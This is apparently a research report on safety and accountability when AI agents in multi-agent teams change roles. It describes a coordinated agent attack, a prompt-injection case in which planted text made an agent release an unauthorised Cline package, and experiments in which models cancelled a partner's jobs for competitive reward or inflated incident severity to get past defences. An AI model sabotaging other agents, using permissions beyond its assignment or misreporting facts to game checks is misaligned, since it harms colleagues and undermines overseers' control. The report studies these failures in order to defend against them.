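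The coordinator influenced more agents than it contacted directly, because those agents often passed parts of their work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator. The coordinator also put some agents in charge of whole projects and appointed recruiters to find volunteers for those projects.

Many agents seem to have joined without an order. The investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The classifying agents found an assignment or a division of labour among the reasons for only 25 of them, though the investigators did not check these classifications closely. The organisation therefore combined central assignment, subcontracting and free choice of roles.

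The agents also developed shared rules. They used HOLD to keep others away from a shared resource, named an "owner" for some resources and used VETO and STOP to block actions. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to make changes. The agent with the copy looked up how long an agent had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked that agent for taking over.

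The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, too little time for anyone to reply. Another discovered that someone had changed its files despite a HOLD. Names were also unreliable. Any agent could post under any name, and one accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 agents then adopted cryptographic signatures, which show that the same key produced a series of messages. But the signatures did not establish who had first claimed a name, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it.

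Other large groups of agents might not organise themselves as the group in this incident did. About 95% of its agents were copies of one internal research model. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain why they followed requests from agents they had never met. The investigators did not examine this possibility. Activity fell sharply after the attack's main coordinators stopped running on 12 July, but many other agents stopped at the same moment, so the incident does not show how much the group depended on its coordinators.

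The investigators estimate that their set of about 1,300 transcripts covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. But many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the team spent only six days at OpenAI. It relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, and those agents made mistakes that took some time to catch. No single document listed which agent had been given which job, so the investigators had to trace assignments from message to message. A record in this form can support a later investigation, but an overseer could not have used it to follow the work as it happened.

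### When a good record brings more work

Agents learn from the tasks they receive, so only the agent that holds a role gains direct experience in it. If the planner assigns roles by past results, learning and role assignment form a feedback loop. Experience in a role changes an agent's behaviour, which affects the results the planner uses to assign the role next time.

Suppose two agents each succeed at 70% of code reviews, and the planner gives each of them one trial. There is a 42% chance that one succeeds and the other fails. If the planner then always picks the agent with the higher success rate, it will never assign another review to the one that failed, even though the two are equally good. The failed agent's rate stays at zero, and the other agent's rate can never fall to zero because it already includes a success.

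The same rule can pick the weaker agent. If one agent succeeds 60% of the time and the other 80%, there is a 12% chance that the weaker agent passes its trial and the stronger one fails. The stronger agent then has no chance to show that it is better.

Practice soon makes the difference real. Suppose an agent's chance of success after *n* further reviews is:

*chance of success = 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.95ⁿ*

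After 50 reviews, the chosen agent succeeds about 88% of the time, while the other is still at 70%. An overseer who compares them will correctly find that the chosen agent is better, but may wrongly conclude that it was better from the start. The other agent's record is a single failure. If the chosen agent drifts or stops working, the team will have to rely on the other one, which nobody has properly tested in the role.

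Specialisation can still be worth this risk. If the planner had divided the 50 reviews equally, both agents would now succeed about 84% of the time, but a company that needs only one reviewer may prefer one that succeeds 88% of the time.

Some of Dochkina's experiments may show such specialisation. Agents in these experiments built up skill profiles and received matching subtasks. An index of role stability was 0.750 in groups of four and 0.906 in groups of 64. But the paper also gives 75% and 91% as the share of unique roles in groups of the same sizes, so it is unclear what these figures measure.

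Ge and Guo (2026), in *Roles with Rails*, describe a system that uses past results openly. Its roles are written instructions for a single underlying model, and it selects a team for each task by ranking them:

*rank score = α × relevance to the task + (1 − α) × past credit*

Here *α* is a weight between 0 and 1. To calculate a role's credit, the system compares the team's results with and without that role and averages the differences over time. Ge and Guo start new roles at zero credit to leave room for exploration without letting untested roles dominate.

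This starting point can still be a serious handicap. The system rescales credit from 0 to 1. If *α* is 0.8, a new role with the lowest credit outranks the role with the most credit only if its relevance is more than 0.25 higher. The credit calculation also does little to help a role that the system has not selected, because removing that role barely changes the team's result.

A planner can weaken the feedback loop by occasionally giving a task to the less experienced agent. In the code-review example, suppose that agent gets 10 of the next 100 reviews. The team completes about 1.6 fewer successful reviews than if the chosen agent did all 100, but the less experienced agent's chance of success rises from 70% to 78%, and its record has ten more results.

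A heavy workload can have the same effect without any planning. In Smith's procedure only idle computers bid, so others get work whenever the favourite is busy. Having agents choose tasks in a fixed order has the opposite effect if the agents learn, because those at the front always find something to do and those at the back may often find nothing left.

Choosing agents by their record can also change a group's behaviour when no agent learns. Suppose one worker scans its changes for security faults, while another skips the scan and finishes sooner. If they share the work equally, half the changes go unscanned. Once the planner sends every task to the faster worker, no changes are scanned, although both workers behave as they did in testing. Giving the slower worker an occasional task would not correct this, because the planner would still judge the workers by speed.

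## What changing roles do to permissions and responsibility

If an agent fills in as a code reviewer for a day and keeps its permission to approve code afterward, it can approve code that nobody asked it to review. The approval will look ordinary in the log because the agent still has that permission.

### The gap between permissions and assignments

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) traces this gap to how companies manage access. They grant permissions by role, which are broad and change slowly, but assign work by task, which is narrow and can change every hour. For example, an account that runs a company's software releases may be able to cancel any job in the project, while the agent using it has a ticket for only one release. The same gap exists for people, since an engineer with access to live systems can restart another team's service, but colleagues will treat this as an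 incident if nobody asked for it.

Kanchi defines a violation, also called a crossing, as an action that changes something and that the software permits but the agent's instructions do not assign. Cancelling a partner's tests would count, but reading the test results would not, because reading changes nothing.

Once agents change roles, their permissions and duties depend on the date. Suppose six agents take turns as reviewer, one day each, and the company withdraws old permissions only once a month. After six days, all six can approve code, although only one has the job. If the company instead assigns a duty before granting the permission, the agent can't do the work, and someone notices immediately. An excess permission causes no trouble until an agent uses it, so operators have a reason to grant permissions early and withdraw them late.

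Excess permissions can increase the harm from an attack, as happened with the coding tool Cline. According to Kanchi, an agent that only sorted fault reports shared credentials with the system that released new versions. An attacker took control of the agent by planting text in its input, which led to the release of an unauthorised package for Cline, which has millions of users.

A role can also end during an action. If a stand-in reviewer opens a change late on Tuesday, loses the role overnight, and approves the change early on Wednesday, software that checked its authority only at the start will accept the approval. Kanchi cites work by Santos-Grueiro on lasting changes that agents make with out-of-date authority. To prevent such changes, the software has to check authority when the change takes effect.

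### When agents use permissions outside their assignment

Kanchi tested eight models in two simulated workplaces. Each episode paired two agents built on the same model, and each agent was told in writing which resources were its own. Nobody instructed the agents to interfere with each other, and no attacker took part.

In one workplace, each agent had to get a software release through a series of automated jobs by round 12, using machines that it shared with its partner. An agent that managed only its own jobs could finish by round 9 or 10. But its permissions also let it cancel or restart its partner's jobs, which cut the partner's score from 100 to 0. Under the competitive reward, each agent earned:

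*reward = 50 + (own score − partner's score) ÷ 2*

An agent that scored 0 earned nothing if its partner scored 100. If it sabotaged its partner so that both scored 0, it earned 50. Under the independent reward, each agent earned its own score, so a partner's failure did not in itself increase an agent's reward.

The main experiment varied the reward, whether the agent's list of possible actions included actions on the partner's jobs, and whether the prompt stated what those actions would achieve. This gave eight combinations, and three models each played 52 episodes of every combination. The table shows how many of the 52 episodes contained a crossing.

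| Reward | Partner's jobs in the list | Effect stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | No | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents had the tool for acting on their partner's jobs in every condition, so permission alone did not produce crossings. They crossed only when the software also listed the action, and most often when they competed and the prompt stated the effect. Their written reasoning fits this explanation, since in 347 of 396 crossings the agent mentioned the reward formula or its standing relative to its partner.

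This result matters for teams whose agents change roles because many programs could build an agent's list of options from its permissions. A former reviewer would then see "approve this change" among its options every day because nobody withdrew the permission. An operator who cannot withdraw permissions quickly could build the list from current assignments instead.

The zeros are less certain than they look. GLM-5 returned empty text in 28% to 35% of its calls when the list left out the partner's jobs, so some of its apparent restraint was a failure to respond. In an earlier, smaller test in the other workplace, GLM-5 crossed in one of ten episodes without a listed action, although the paper's text says no model did. It is also unclear whether the agents gave up an honest route that would have worked, because the agent that started behind did not finish its own release in any of the 1,247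 episodes.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, crossed in none of 100 episodes, though only about 80 of these listed the action as an option. When the models explained a refusal, they mentioned harm or fairness in about 88% of cases and ownership or scope in only about 28%. Restraint based mainly on harm or fairness may not cover every role change. For example, a model that avoids harm but pays little attention to assignments might still approve a colleague's urgent fix after it has stopped being a reviewer, because it sees nobody who would be harmed. Kanchi also warns that Opus 5.5 may have recognised that it was in a test. GPT-6 Astra never crossed either, but it returned almost no text, so its result is weak evidence.

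### Enforcing assignments while agents work

Kanchi tested two defences in the other workplace, where two security analysts each had to resolve an incident before a deadline. They needed the same escalation slot, which went to the incident with the higher severity rating. With a sensible schedule, both could finish with two rounds to spare, so any missed deadline was avoidable.

A reference monitor is a program that checks every action before it takes effect. This one looked up who owned the resource and blocked the action if the owner was another agent. The alternative was a judge, a smaller language model that read the proposed action and the list of assignments, then allowed or blocked the action.

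Without a defence, Sonnet 4.5 agents crossed in 27 of 40 episodes, and their partners missed avoidable deadlines in 15. For DeepSeek, the figures were 24 and 14. Both defences stopped every crossing. With a defence, partners missed avoidable deadlines in only one episode, which involved Sonnet 4.5 and the judge. GLM-5 crossed in only three undefended episodes and caused no missed deadlines.

The monitor was certain to stop every crossing because it refused exactly what the experiment counted as a crossing. The fall in missed deadlines is more useful because it shows that most of the harm came from crossings and that agents did not find another way to do the same damage.

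An agent could still take the slot from its partner by raising the severity of its own incident above the level the facts justified. Neither defence blocked this, because the incident was the agent's own. It happened in five defended episodes and caused the one remaining missed deadline. In the coding team, a worker could mark its own routine change as urgent to move ahead of another worker in the queue. The company would need to check the urgency against something the worker does not control, such as customers' fault reports.

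Kanchi argues that companies cannot set permissions separately for every task. The monitor can still enforce task-level limits because the experiment keeps a complete record of who owns what. In a team that changes roles, those limits are correct only if the record is up to date. If the planner reassigns the review in a message and the record changes an hour later, the monitor will block the new reviewer and admit the old one for that hour. Kanchi did not test assignments that change during an episode. The study is also a single-author preprint, with two agents at a time in simulated settings.

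### Separation of duties when roles rotate

Separation of duties is the rule that nobody may both carry out a step of a task and check it. In the coding team, the agent that writes a change must not approve it. Companies often enforce this by assigning the two roles to different people, which works as long as people stay in their roles.

A rule against being worker and reviewer at the same time does not stop agents from reviewing their own work when roles rotate. An agent can edit a file as a worker on Monday and approve it as the reviewer on Tuesday. If three of six agents have edited a piece of work, a reviewer chosen at random has a 50% chance of being one of them. Excluding only the most recent editor only lowers that chance to 40%, because two of the remaining five agents have also edited the work.

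The problem grows as the work accumulates edits. If each edit comes from one of the six agents, chosen at random each time, the probability that a given agent has edited the work at least once is 1 − (5/6)ⁿ after *n* edits. This is about 52% after four edits and 84% after ten.

The rule therefore has to refer to the work as well as the role, so that an agent may review a piece of work only if it has not contributed to that work since the last approved version. To apply this rule, the software needs a record of who contributed what to each piece of work and when, including any plans or parts that one agent passed to another. This record has to stay attached to the work when someone copies or splits it. It can't identify agents by role alone, because different agents may hold the role of "worker" at different times. Agents' own names are also unreliable if any agent can use any name, as happened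 on the message board in the Hugging Face attack.

A check that looks at each action separately cannot apply the rule, because Monday's edit and Tuesday's approval are each permitted and assigned, and they break the rule only in combination. Kanchi cites a proof by Pandey and colleagues that approving actions one at a time does not guarantee that the whole system follows its rules.

The planner also has to think ahead about who will review each change. Once all six agents have contributed to a change, none of them may review it, and the team needs a new agent or a person to do so. Keeping one agent off each piece of work avoids this, but leaves one fewer agent to edit it.

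Even an agent that had no part in the work may not be an independent reviewer. If each reviewer misses 20% of serious faults, two independent reviewers would both miss only 4% of them. Two copies of one model that load the same notes may overlook the same faults, so together they could still miss close to 20%. The history should therefore also show which model and shared memory each reviewer used.

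Rotating roles is still useful for oversight. Some companies rotate staff, or require them to take leave, so that whoever takes over their work can discover anything they were hiding. Rotation also gives more agents experience of the role. If a company keeps a history of each agent's contributions, it can keep these benefits without letting agents review their own work.

### Checking messages against a role contract

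An agent can also leave its role by doing work that belongs to another role. For example, a reviewer might start planning the next release, and the workers might follow its plan because it appears in the shared conversation. *ATC* (Maliha, Pramanik and Jha, 2026) proposes checking each message against a role contract before the other agents see it. The contract lists what an agent in that role must and must not do, and what kinds of statement it may make.

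A small model called an encoder turns the message into a list of numbers that represents the kind of work it does. Sample messages define a region for each role. The method then adds up four measures:

*drift score = distance from own role + overlap with other roles + 0.5 × statements of a forbidden kind + 0.75 × broken rules*

In a pilot analysis, messages that kept to the agent's role scored 0.36 on average, and those that departed from it scored 1.47. The method then finds the nearest point inside the agent's own region, penalizing overlap with other roles, and has a language model rewrite the message to match that point. For example, an agent that carries out decisions wrote that it would mark a request as approved, and the rewritten message said it would wait for another agent to confirm the approval.

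Maliha and colleagues tested the method on simulated company workflows with 12 agents from at least five model families. Teams using it completed 76.4% of tasks, compared with 66.8% for the best alternative, a fixed workflow, and 59.2% for role instructions alone. An automated judge rated 93.5% of messages as fitting their role, compared with 78.2% for the fixed workflow. On a benchmark of software repairs, the method solved 44.2% of problems and the fixed workflow solved 36.4%.

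Task success is the strongest of this evidence, because the method is designed to reduce the drift score. Rewriting every message should roughly double the number of model calls, but the reported average rose only from 13.6 with the fixed workflow to 15.2. The count may leave out some of the rewriting.

The test closest to a role change revised an earlier decision and measured whether agents respected the new division of work. The method completed 72.1% of those tasks, while the fixed workflow completed 58.6%. But roles stayed fixed throughout the study. If a worker becomes the reviewer and the controller still uses that agent's old contract, the controller will rewrite proper reviews to look like a worker's messages. Also, because contracts describe kinds of work, one that lets reviewers approve changes will let them approve their own, unless someone adds a rule that checks who contributed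 to each change.

Rewriting also creates a problem for investigators, because the agent named on a message did not write all of it. Maliha and colleagues log both the original and rewritten versions, and any company using such a method would need to do the same.

### Adjusting authority to risk

A role contract gives an agent the same authority on every task. Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, proposes varying it. Each time a principal agent hands over a task, it picks a sub-agent and a delegation degree *α* between 0 and 1. At 0 the sub-agent only makes a recommendation, and at 1 it acts without review. In between, the system blends the sub-agent's action with a standard one. The choice minimises:

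*λ × chance of an unsafe decision + (1 − λ) × cost of the work*

The chance of an unsafe decision must also stay below a fixed limit. In the proposed medical test, a decision counts as unsafe if *α* exceeds 0.70 for a severely ill patient. A neural network learns to set the weight *λ*, which is meant to rise with risk. A coding team could let a worker release spelling corrections without approval but require approval for changes to payments.

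Blending works for decisions about quantities, such as how much of each stock to buy, but not for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a change. For those, a company would have to translate *α* into something else, such as the fraction of approvals that a person checks.

The learning rule also has a flaw as written. The network that sets *λ* is trained to make the same weighted sum small, which it can do most easily by putting all the weight on the smaller part. Suppose the chance of an unsafe decision is 0.3 and the cost is 0.1. Equal weights give 0.2, but ignoring safety gives 0.1. The network would therefore learn to give safety the least weight where decisions are most dangerous, leaving only the fixed limits as protection. Sun proves that a higher *λ* produces safer decisions, but the proof starts by assuming nearly the same thing.

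The proposal divides responsibility along a chain of agents. If the planner delegates to a worker with degree 0.8, and that worker delegates to another with degree 0.5, the formula gives the first worker 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4 and the second 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Sun states that the shares add up to 1, but here they add up to 0.8. The missing 0.2 would sensibly belong to the planner. A bigger weakness is that the shares measure who held authority, not who made the mistake. If the first worker delegates with degree 1 and passes on a faulty plan, its share is zero.

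The first version of the paper, from April 2026, describes planned tests in medicine, finance and education but reports no experimental results. The three approaches differ in what they control and in what information they need after a role change.

| Approach | What it controls | What must be up to date after a role change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference monitor (Kanchi) | Actions on another agent's resources | The record of who owns what | Simulated tests with two agents and fixed assignments |
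| Role contracts (Maliha and colleagues) | The kind of work in each message | The contract that applies to each agent | Benchmark tests with fixed roles |
| Delegation degree (Sun) | How far an agent may act alone | Estimates of risk and of the new agent's reliability | No results in the first version |

For teams in use today, the monitor is the easiest to justify, because it is simple and its tests directly measured harm to a partner. Companies could add a contract check for messages that lead other agents to act. Varying authority with risk is also sensible, and companies can do it with fixed limits instead of the learned weight.

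### What a log must contain

After a failure, an investigator needs to know who did what and who was supposed to do it. According to Qi and colleagues, methods for identifying the agent at fault need the user's request, the system's configuration and the full sequence of actions, and gaps in the log bias the methods' conclusions. When roles change and agents learn, the initial configuration is not enough.

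| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Assignments, with start and end times | Whose job was it at that moment? |
| Permissions at each action | Could the software have prevented it? |
| The options and instructions shown to the agent | What prompted the agent to do it? |
| Messages and tool results, before and after any rewriting | What did each agent know, and what did it write? |
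| The version of each agent's weights, notes and tools | Which policy made the decision? |

The options shown to an agent are easy to overlook. Kanchi describes an insider who adds a partner's jobs to an agent's list of options and waits. The insider never changes the agent's task or permissions, but the agent does the damage and appears responsible for it in the log. An honest developer can cause the same problem by listing too many options.

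Logs also need protection from later changes. Kanchi used hash chains, in which every entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, the codes that follow no longer match. Matching codes show that nobody has edited the log, but not that it was complete or accurate to begin with.

### Finding the agent and step at fault

Reading such logs takes a long time, so researchers have tried to automate the work. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, built from 184 failures by 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

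The benchmark's task is to find the decisive error in a failed run. An investigator replaces one wrong action with a correct one and lets the run continue from there. If the run then succeeds, the error was decisive. If several errors pass this test, the earliest counts as the cause.

In the 2025 study, the best automated method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, but the best for identifying the exact step was right in only 14.2%. On the longer logs from a carefully designed team of five agents, the best step accuracy was 8.77%.

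Scores have since improved, but the methods are still unreliable. *DeFA* (2026) reports results for one of the original methods, in which a model reads the log step by step until it finds a mistake. With three different models, the method named the right agent in 41.3% to 46.7% of cases and the exact step in 22.3% to 27.2%. It came within three steps of the error in about 60% of cases. Specialised methods can do better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) claims the best step accuracy on both parts of the benchmark, but still finds the step much harder to identify than the agent. In tests with a small model, *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports many guesses more than 30 steps from the error on the longer logs.

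These scores are measured against uncertain labels. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out that the definition involves changing a step and seeing what happens, but the experts produced the labels by reading logs. A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids this problem. Its developers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only those that then failed, which produced 12,326 failures with a known cause (*ReCast*, 2026). However, an inserted error may be easier to recognise than a natural one, and real failures often have several causes.

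*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that methods now find nearly all the errors in the benchmark's single-agent runs, so it tests only on multi-agent runs. Interaction between agents evidently makes errors harder to find, and changing roles would add more uncertainty.

A method can also find the decisive error without settling who is responsible. Suppose a worker introduces a fault at step 5 and the reviewer misses it at step 9. Correcting either step would have prevented the failure, so the benchmark's rule attributes the failure to the worker. But the company uses a reviewer to catch workers' mistakes. If the planner had put an untested agent in the reviewer's role that morning, that assignment may be the decision that most needs to change. Qi and colleagues warn that research often fails to separate where a failure appears, what caused it and who is responsible.

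Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* that responsibility belongs to the whole system throughout its life, and that developers need measures they can trace and verify. In their own ratings of ten published systems, one for each type of application, none had security safeguards and only one had full support for governance. Their view fits failures in which no single agent is faulty, such as high prices that result from two pricing programs interacting. The risk is that nobody answers for such a failure. A company can reduce this risk by naming a person responsible for each part of the system, including the rules for assigning roles and the withdrawal of permissions.

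### Why learning complicates replay

An investigator can test a suspected cause of a failure by rerunning the work with one thing changed. Qi and colleagues describe methods that treat a conclusion from a log as a guess and check it with such replays. A replay is informative only if the agents behave as they did when the failure occurred.

Take the reviewer that rejected 90% of untested changes in March and 40% in June. An untested change got through in March and caused a failure, and an investigator resubmits it 100 times in June. The June reviewer approves it about 60 times, so the investigator concludes that the review process was bound to fail. But the March reviewer would have approved it only about ten times. The original failure was mostly bad luck, and the more serious problem is that the reviewer has since learned to approve most untested changes.

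The company therefore has to restore the reviewer's state from March, along with its partners' states and any shared memory they used. If the agents learned only through text, saved copies of their notes may be enough, as long as the model is still available. If their weights changed, the provider has to keep every version, even for a product that changes as often as Cursor's Composer.

Restoring the agents still does not reproduce the exact run, because their outputs are partly random. One successful replay after a correction is weak evidence that the correction worked, since the run might have succeeded without it. The investigator has to repeat the run many times with and without the correction and compare the failure rates.

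The cause may also lie outside the failed run. If the reviewer approved the change because of a note it saved six weeks earlier, that day's log doesn't contain the original mistake. *Artifact-to-Capability* describes a method that suits such cases. In experiments on the board game Gomoku, it freezes the set of things an agent has learned and intervenes on that set instead of on single steps. An investigator of the coding team could similarly delete the note, keep everything else the same and see whether the reviewer still approves the change.

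## Learning methods for changing partners, teams and tasks

Permissions and logs limit the damage when an agent gets a new role or partner, but they don't help the agent do its work. Researchers have developed several methods for training agents to cope with such changes. Nearly all aim to increase task reward, which can stay high while an agent breaks a rule. For example, a worker that adapts quickly to a lenient reviewer gets more changes accepted, including untested ones. An operator therefore also needs to know whether a method preserves safety constraints, such as the rule that no agent may approve its own code.

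### Working with an unfamiliar partner

In ad hoc teamwork, an agent must cooperate with partners it has not met before, without joint training or an agreed way to communicate. Peter Stone and colleagues proposed this as a formal challenge in 2010, according to *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022). *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) says that work on the problem usually assumes that the agents have not coordinated beforehand, that the learner does not control its teammates, and that the teammates are cooperative. A new reviewer from another company would fit the first two assumptions but might not fit the third, because workers and reviewers may earn rewards for different things.

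One common method is type inference. As *Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration* (2024) explains, the agent uses past interactions to estimate the probability that its partner belongs to each of several defined types. Suppose a worker knows two types of reviewer. A strict one rejects an untested change 80% of the time, and a lenient one rejects it 20% of the time. After each rejection, the worker updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

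*new odds of strict = old odds × (0.8 ÷ 0.2)*

If the worker starts with even odds, one rejection makes them 4 to 1, or 80%. A second makes them 16 to 1, or 94%. After ten rejections, the odds are about a million to one.

If a lenient reviewer then takes over, each acceptance divides the odds by four, so the worker needs ten more acceptances than rejections to get back to even odds. This takes about 17 reviews on average, because the lenient reviewer still rejects some changes. A longer history lengthens the delay. After 100 reviews by the strict reviewer, the worker will have seen about 60 more rejections than acceptances, and undoing them takes about another 100 reviews.

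The worker can adapt faster by forgetting. One way is to assume a 5% chance before each review that the reviewer has changed type:

*belief before the next review = 0.95 × old belief + 0.05 × (1 − old belief)*

The worker's belief that its reviewer is strict now never rises above about 98%, and two acceptances in a row lower it to 43%. The worker recognises a lenient replacement after about three reviews instead of 17. But a strict reviewer accepts two untested changes in a row about three times in every 100 reviews, and each time the worker wrongly concludes that it has a lenient one.

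Change-point detection keeps all the evidence until recent observations stop fitting it, then starts again. For example, the worker could return to even odds whenever at least four of the last five reviews were acceptances. Any five reviews meet this condition about 74% of the time with a lenient reviewer and 0.7% with a strict one. This produces fewer false alarms, but the worker needs at least four reviews to react. Starting again also discards what the worker had learned about the strict reviewer, which may be back the next day.

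Neither remedy helps if the partner doesn't match any type on the list. If a reviewer rejects half of all untested changes, the numbers of acceptances and rejections will differ by about eight after 100 reviews, just by chance. Under the original rule, the worker would then put the odds at about 65,000 to one in favour of a wrong type.

Type inference helps an agent find the action that gets the most reward with its current partner, so it does not ensure that the agent keeps following a constraint. A worker that recognises a lenient reviewer has learned that it can skip the tests. Forgetting has one safety advantage because it keeps the agent from becoming certain about its partner. A worker that is only 98% sure that its reviewer is strict has more reason to check its own code than one that is certain, since a lenient reviewer might miss its mistakes.

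Seldonian methods, which the 2025 paper applies to ad hoc teamwork, accept a policy only if the data show, with a chosen level of confidence, that it keeps unwanted behaviour below a limit. This guarantee depends on the partners assumed in the calculation, so it might not hold with an unexpected kind of reviewer.

### Several agents in a changing team

A company may need several of its agents to work with outside agents, in a mix that varies by task. In *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024) give the example of a warehouse where three robots from two companies must lift a box together. They use a small game to show why copying one well-trained agent is not enough.

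In a simple game, three agents independently pick 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them picks 1. A company controls some of the agents, and each of the others picks 1 with probability 1/3. If the company controls one agent, the team wins with probability 4/9 whatever that agent does. If it controls two and gives both the same policy, the best result is still 4/9. But if one always picks 1 and the other always picks 0, the team wins whenever the third agent picks 0, which raises the probability to 2/3. The two agents need different roles, but training an agent as the only controlled member of a team doesn't teach it this, because its choice doesn't affect the team's chance of winning.

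The paper's learning method, POAM, replaces the list of partner types with a learned description. A network condenses what an agent has seen and done so far into a list of numbers. During training, it learns to produce summaries that other networks can use to predict what the teammates see and do. The agent's policy takes the summary as an input.

In a predator-prey game and four StarCraft tasks, POAM finished with higher rewards than the comparison methods in three of the five. Its rewards fell with teammates that were not in its training, even though they came from the same five learning algorithms and differed only in their random starting points. With these new teammates, it still did significantly better in three tasks than a version without the teammate summary.

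Wang and colleagues changed the team only between episodes when they tested POAM, so their results don't show how it handles a change during a task, such as a planner replacing the reviewer in the middle of a repair. Earlier methods also assume that the number and type of teammates stay constant within a run, according to *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023). Wang and colleagues assume that outside agents are not trying to lower the team's reward, and they warn that POAM may work badly when roles differ greatly. The agents in their tests earned rewards only for catching prey or defeating enemies, so the tests don't show whether agents would keep a rule that reduced their reward.

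### Training with varied partners and testing with new ones

An agent that trains only with the same few partners can come to depend on their habits. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) warns that such overfitting can be extremely brittle. A common remedy is to train with a varied population, as Weis and colleagues did when they mixed learning agents with fixed strategies. Partners that developers train separately may still behave alike, so some methods reward them for being different. One such method, BRDiv, trains partners to do well with copies of themselves and badly with one another. *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent typically has to learn substantially different behaviour to work with a new BRDiv partner.

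To check whether such training works, testers need partners that the agent has never met. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built 21 games and about 85 tests for this purpose. The tested agents know the game but not the "background population" they will meet, and they do not learn during the test. In some tests they form the majority alongside a few unfamiliar agents, while in others they are visitors in a group with its own conventions. A third kind of test fills every place with copies of one agent to see what would happen if every agent behaved that way.

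Some groups scored well with their training partners but poorly with new ones. In two coordination games, agents that shared their rewards during training learned only to cooperate, so partners that defected could exploit them. But in a version of the river-cleaning game described earlier, only agents trained with shared rewards did significantly better than chance.

A fixed division of labour also caused failures. In a game about chemical reactions, one group of agents did well in training and with unfamiliar partners but badly when every player was a copy of the same agent. Some of its members had learned specialised jobs that worked only if others did the rest. A coding team could have the same problem if its planner replaced a specialised reviewer with a second copy of a worker.

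Melting Pot's main score is the tested agents' own reward, but testers can also record how the background agents fare. This second measurement is closer to a safety measure because it can reveal agents that do well by harming others. Agents trained with shared rewards usually left the background agents better off.

A high score in tests with new partners may not reflect cooperation. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed a Melting Pot contest with 23 teams and 51 held-out tests. Some low-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions than some high-scoring ones. The top entries were more likely to do well in tests that required none of the cooperative abilities in the analysis, and the winner reportedly used hand-written rules for particular games. The estimates of each entry's abilities are uncertain because some abilities mattered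 in only a few tests. Still, an operator who chose agents by total score could easily have chosen ones that cooperate less well.

### Roles learned by reinforcement learning

Besides adapting to their partners, as in the methods above, agents can learn their roles. *ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) represents a role as a list of numbers that shapes an agent's policy. Each agent draws its role at random, with probabilities that depend on what it observes, so the role can change during a game. Two extra terms in the training objective encourage agents with similar roles to share what they learn and to specialise in parts of the task.

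*RODE* (2020) first groups the available actions by what they do. Each group becomes a role with its own policy. A selector picks a role for each agent, and the role's policy then chooses among the actions in its group. The policies can transfer to tasks with three times as many agents.

The ROMA paper describes its roles as identifiable, but each role is a list of numbers, so a person has to watch what agents with that role do to learn what it means. That meaning can shift if training continues. RODE's roles are easier to inspect, because a person can list the actions in each group. In the coding team, a group with "edit file" and "run tests" would look like a worker's role, but the list would not show when the agent should use those actions, or on whose work.

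Both methods are designed to learn roles that raise the team's reward. If a team gets more reward when the author of a change also approves it, training will favour a role that does both. A designer could keep "edit" and "approve" in separate groups, but RODE's selector could still give one agent both roles in turn, so the company would need a record of who contributed to each change.

### Forgetting and elastic weight consolidation

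An agent that learns by updating its weights can lose an old ability while learning a new one, because training on the new task changes weights that the old ability depends on. This is called catastrophic forgetting. The agent could lose a refusal or a habit of checking in the same way.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, which penalises changes to weights that mattered earlier. When an agent moves from task A to task B, training minimises:

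*total loss = loss on B + sum over all weights of (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − aᵢ)²*

The loss measures error. For each weight *i*, *θᵢ* is its current value and *aᵢ* is its value after task A. Its importance, *Fᵢ*, reflects how strongly small changes in the weight affect the network's outputs on task A. *λ* sets how much the old task counts. The penalty discourages moving weights away from their old values, more strongly for important weights. With *λ* at 1, moving a weight 0.5 away from *aᵢ* adds 1.25 to the loss if its importance is 10, but only 0.0125 if its importance is 0.1.

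Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained agents on ten Atari games in turn. With ordinary training, no agent learned to play more than one game, whereas agents trained with the penalty learned several. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the method's image-recognition tests. They confirmed that it greatly reduces forgetting, but found that it slightly slows the learning of new tasks.

A developer could use EWC to protect a safety constraint by treating examples of the constraint as task A, but the protection would be incomplete. If the loss on the new task falls at a steady rate *g* as a weight moves, the weight settles at a distance of *g* ÷ (*λF*) from its old value. Greater importance (*F*) shortens that distance but never reduces it to zero, so a large enough reward for breaking the rule will still move the weights. Importance is also averaged over examples, so a situation that makes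 up one example in 10,000 has very little effect on it, even if the rule matters most there.

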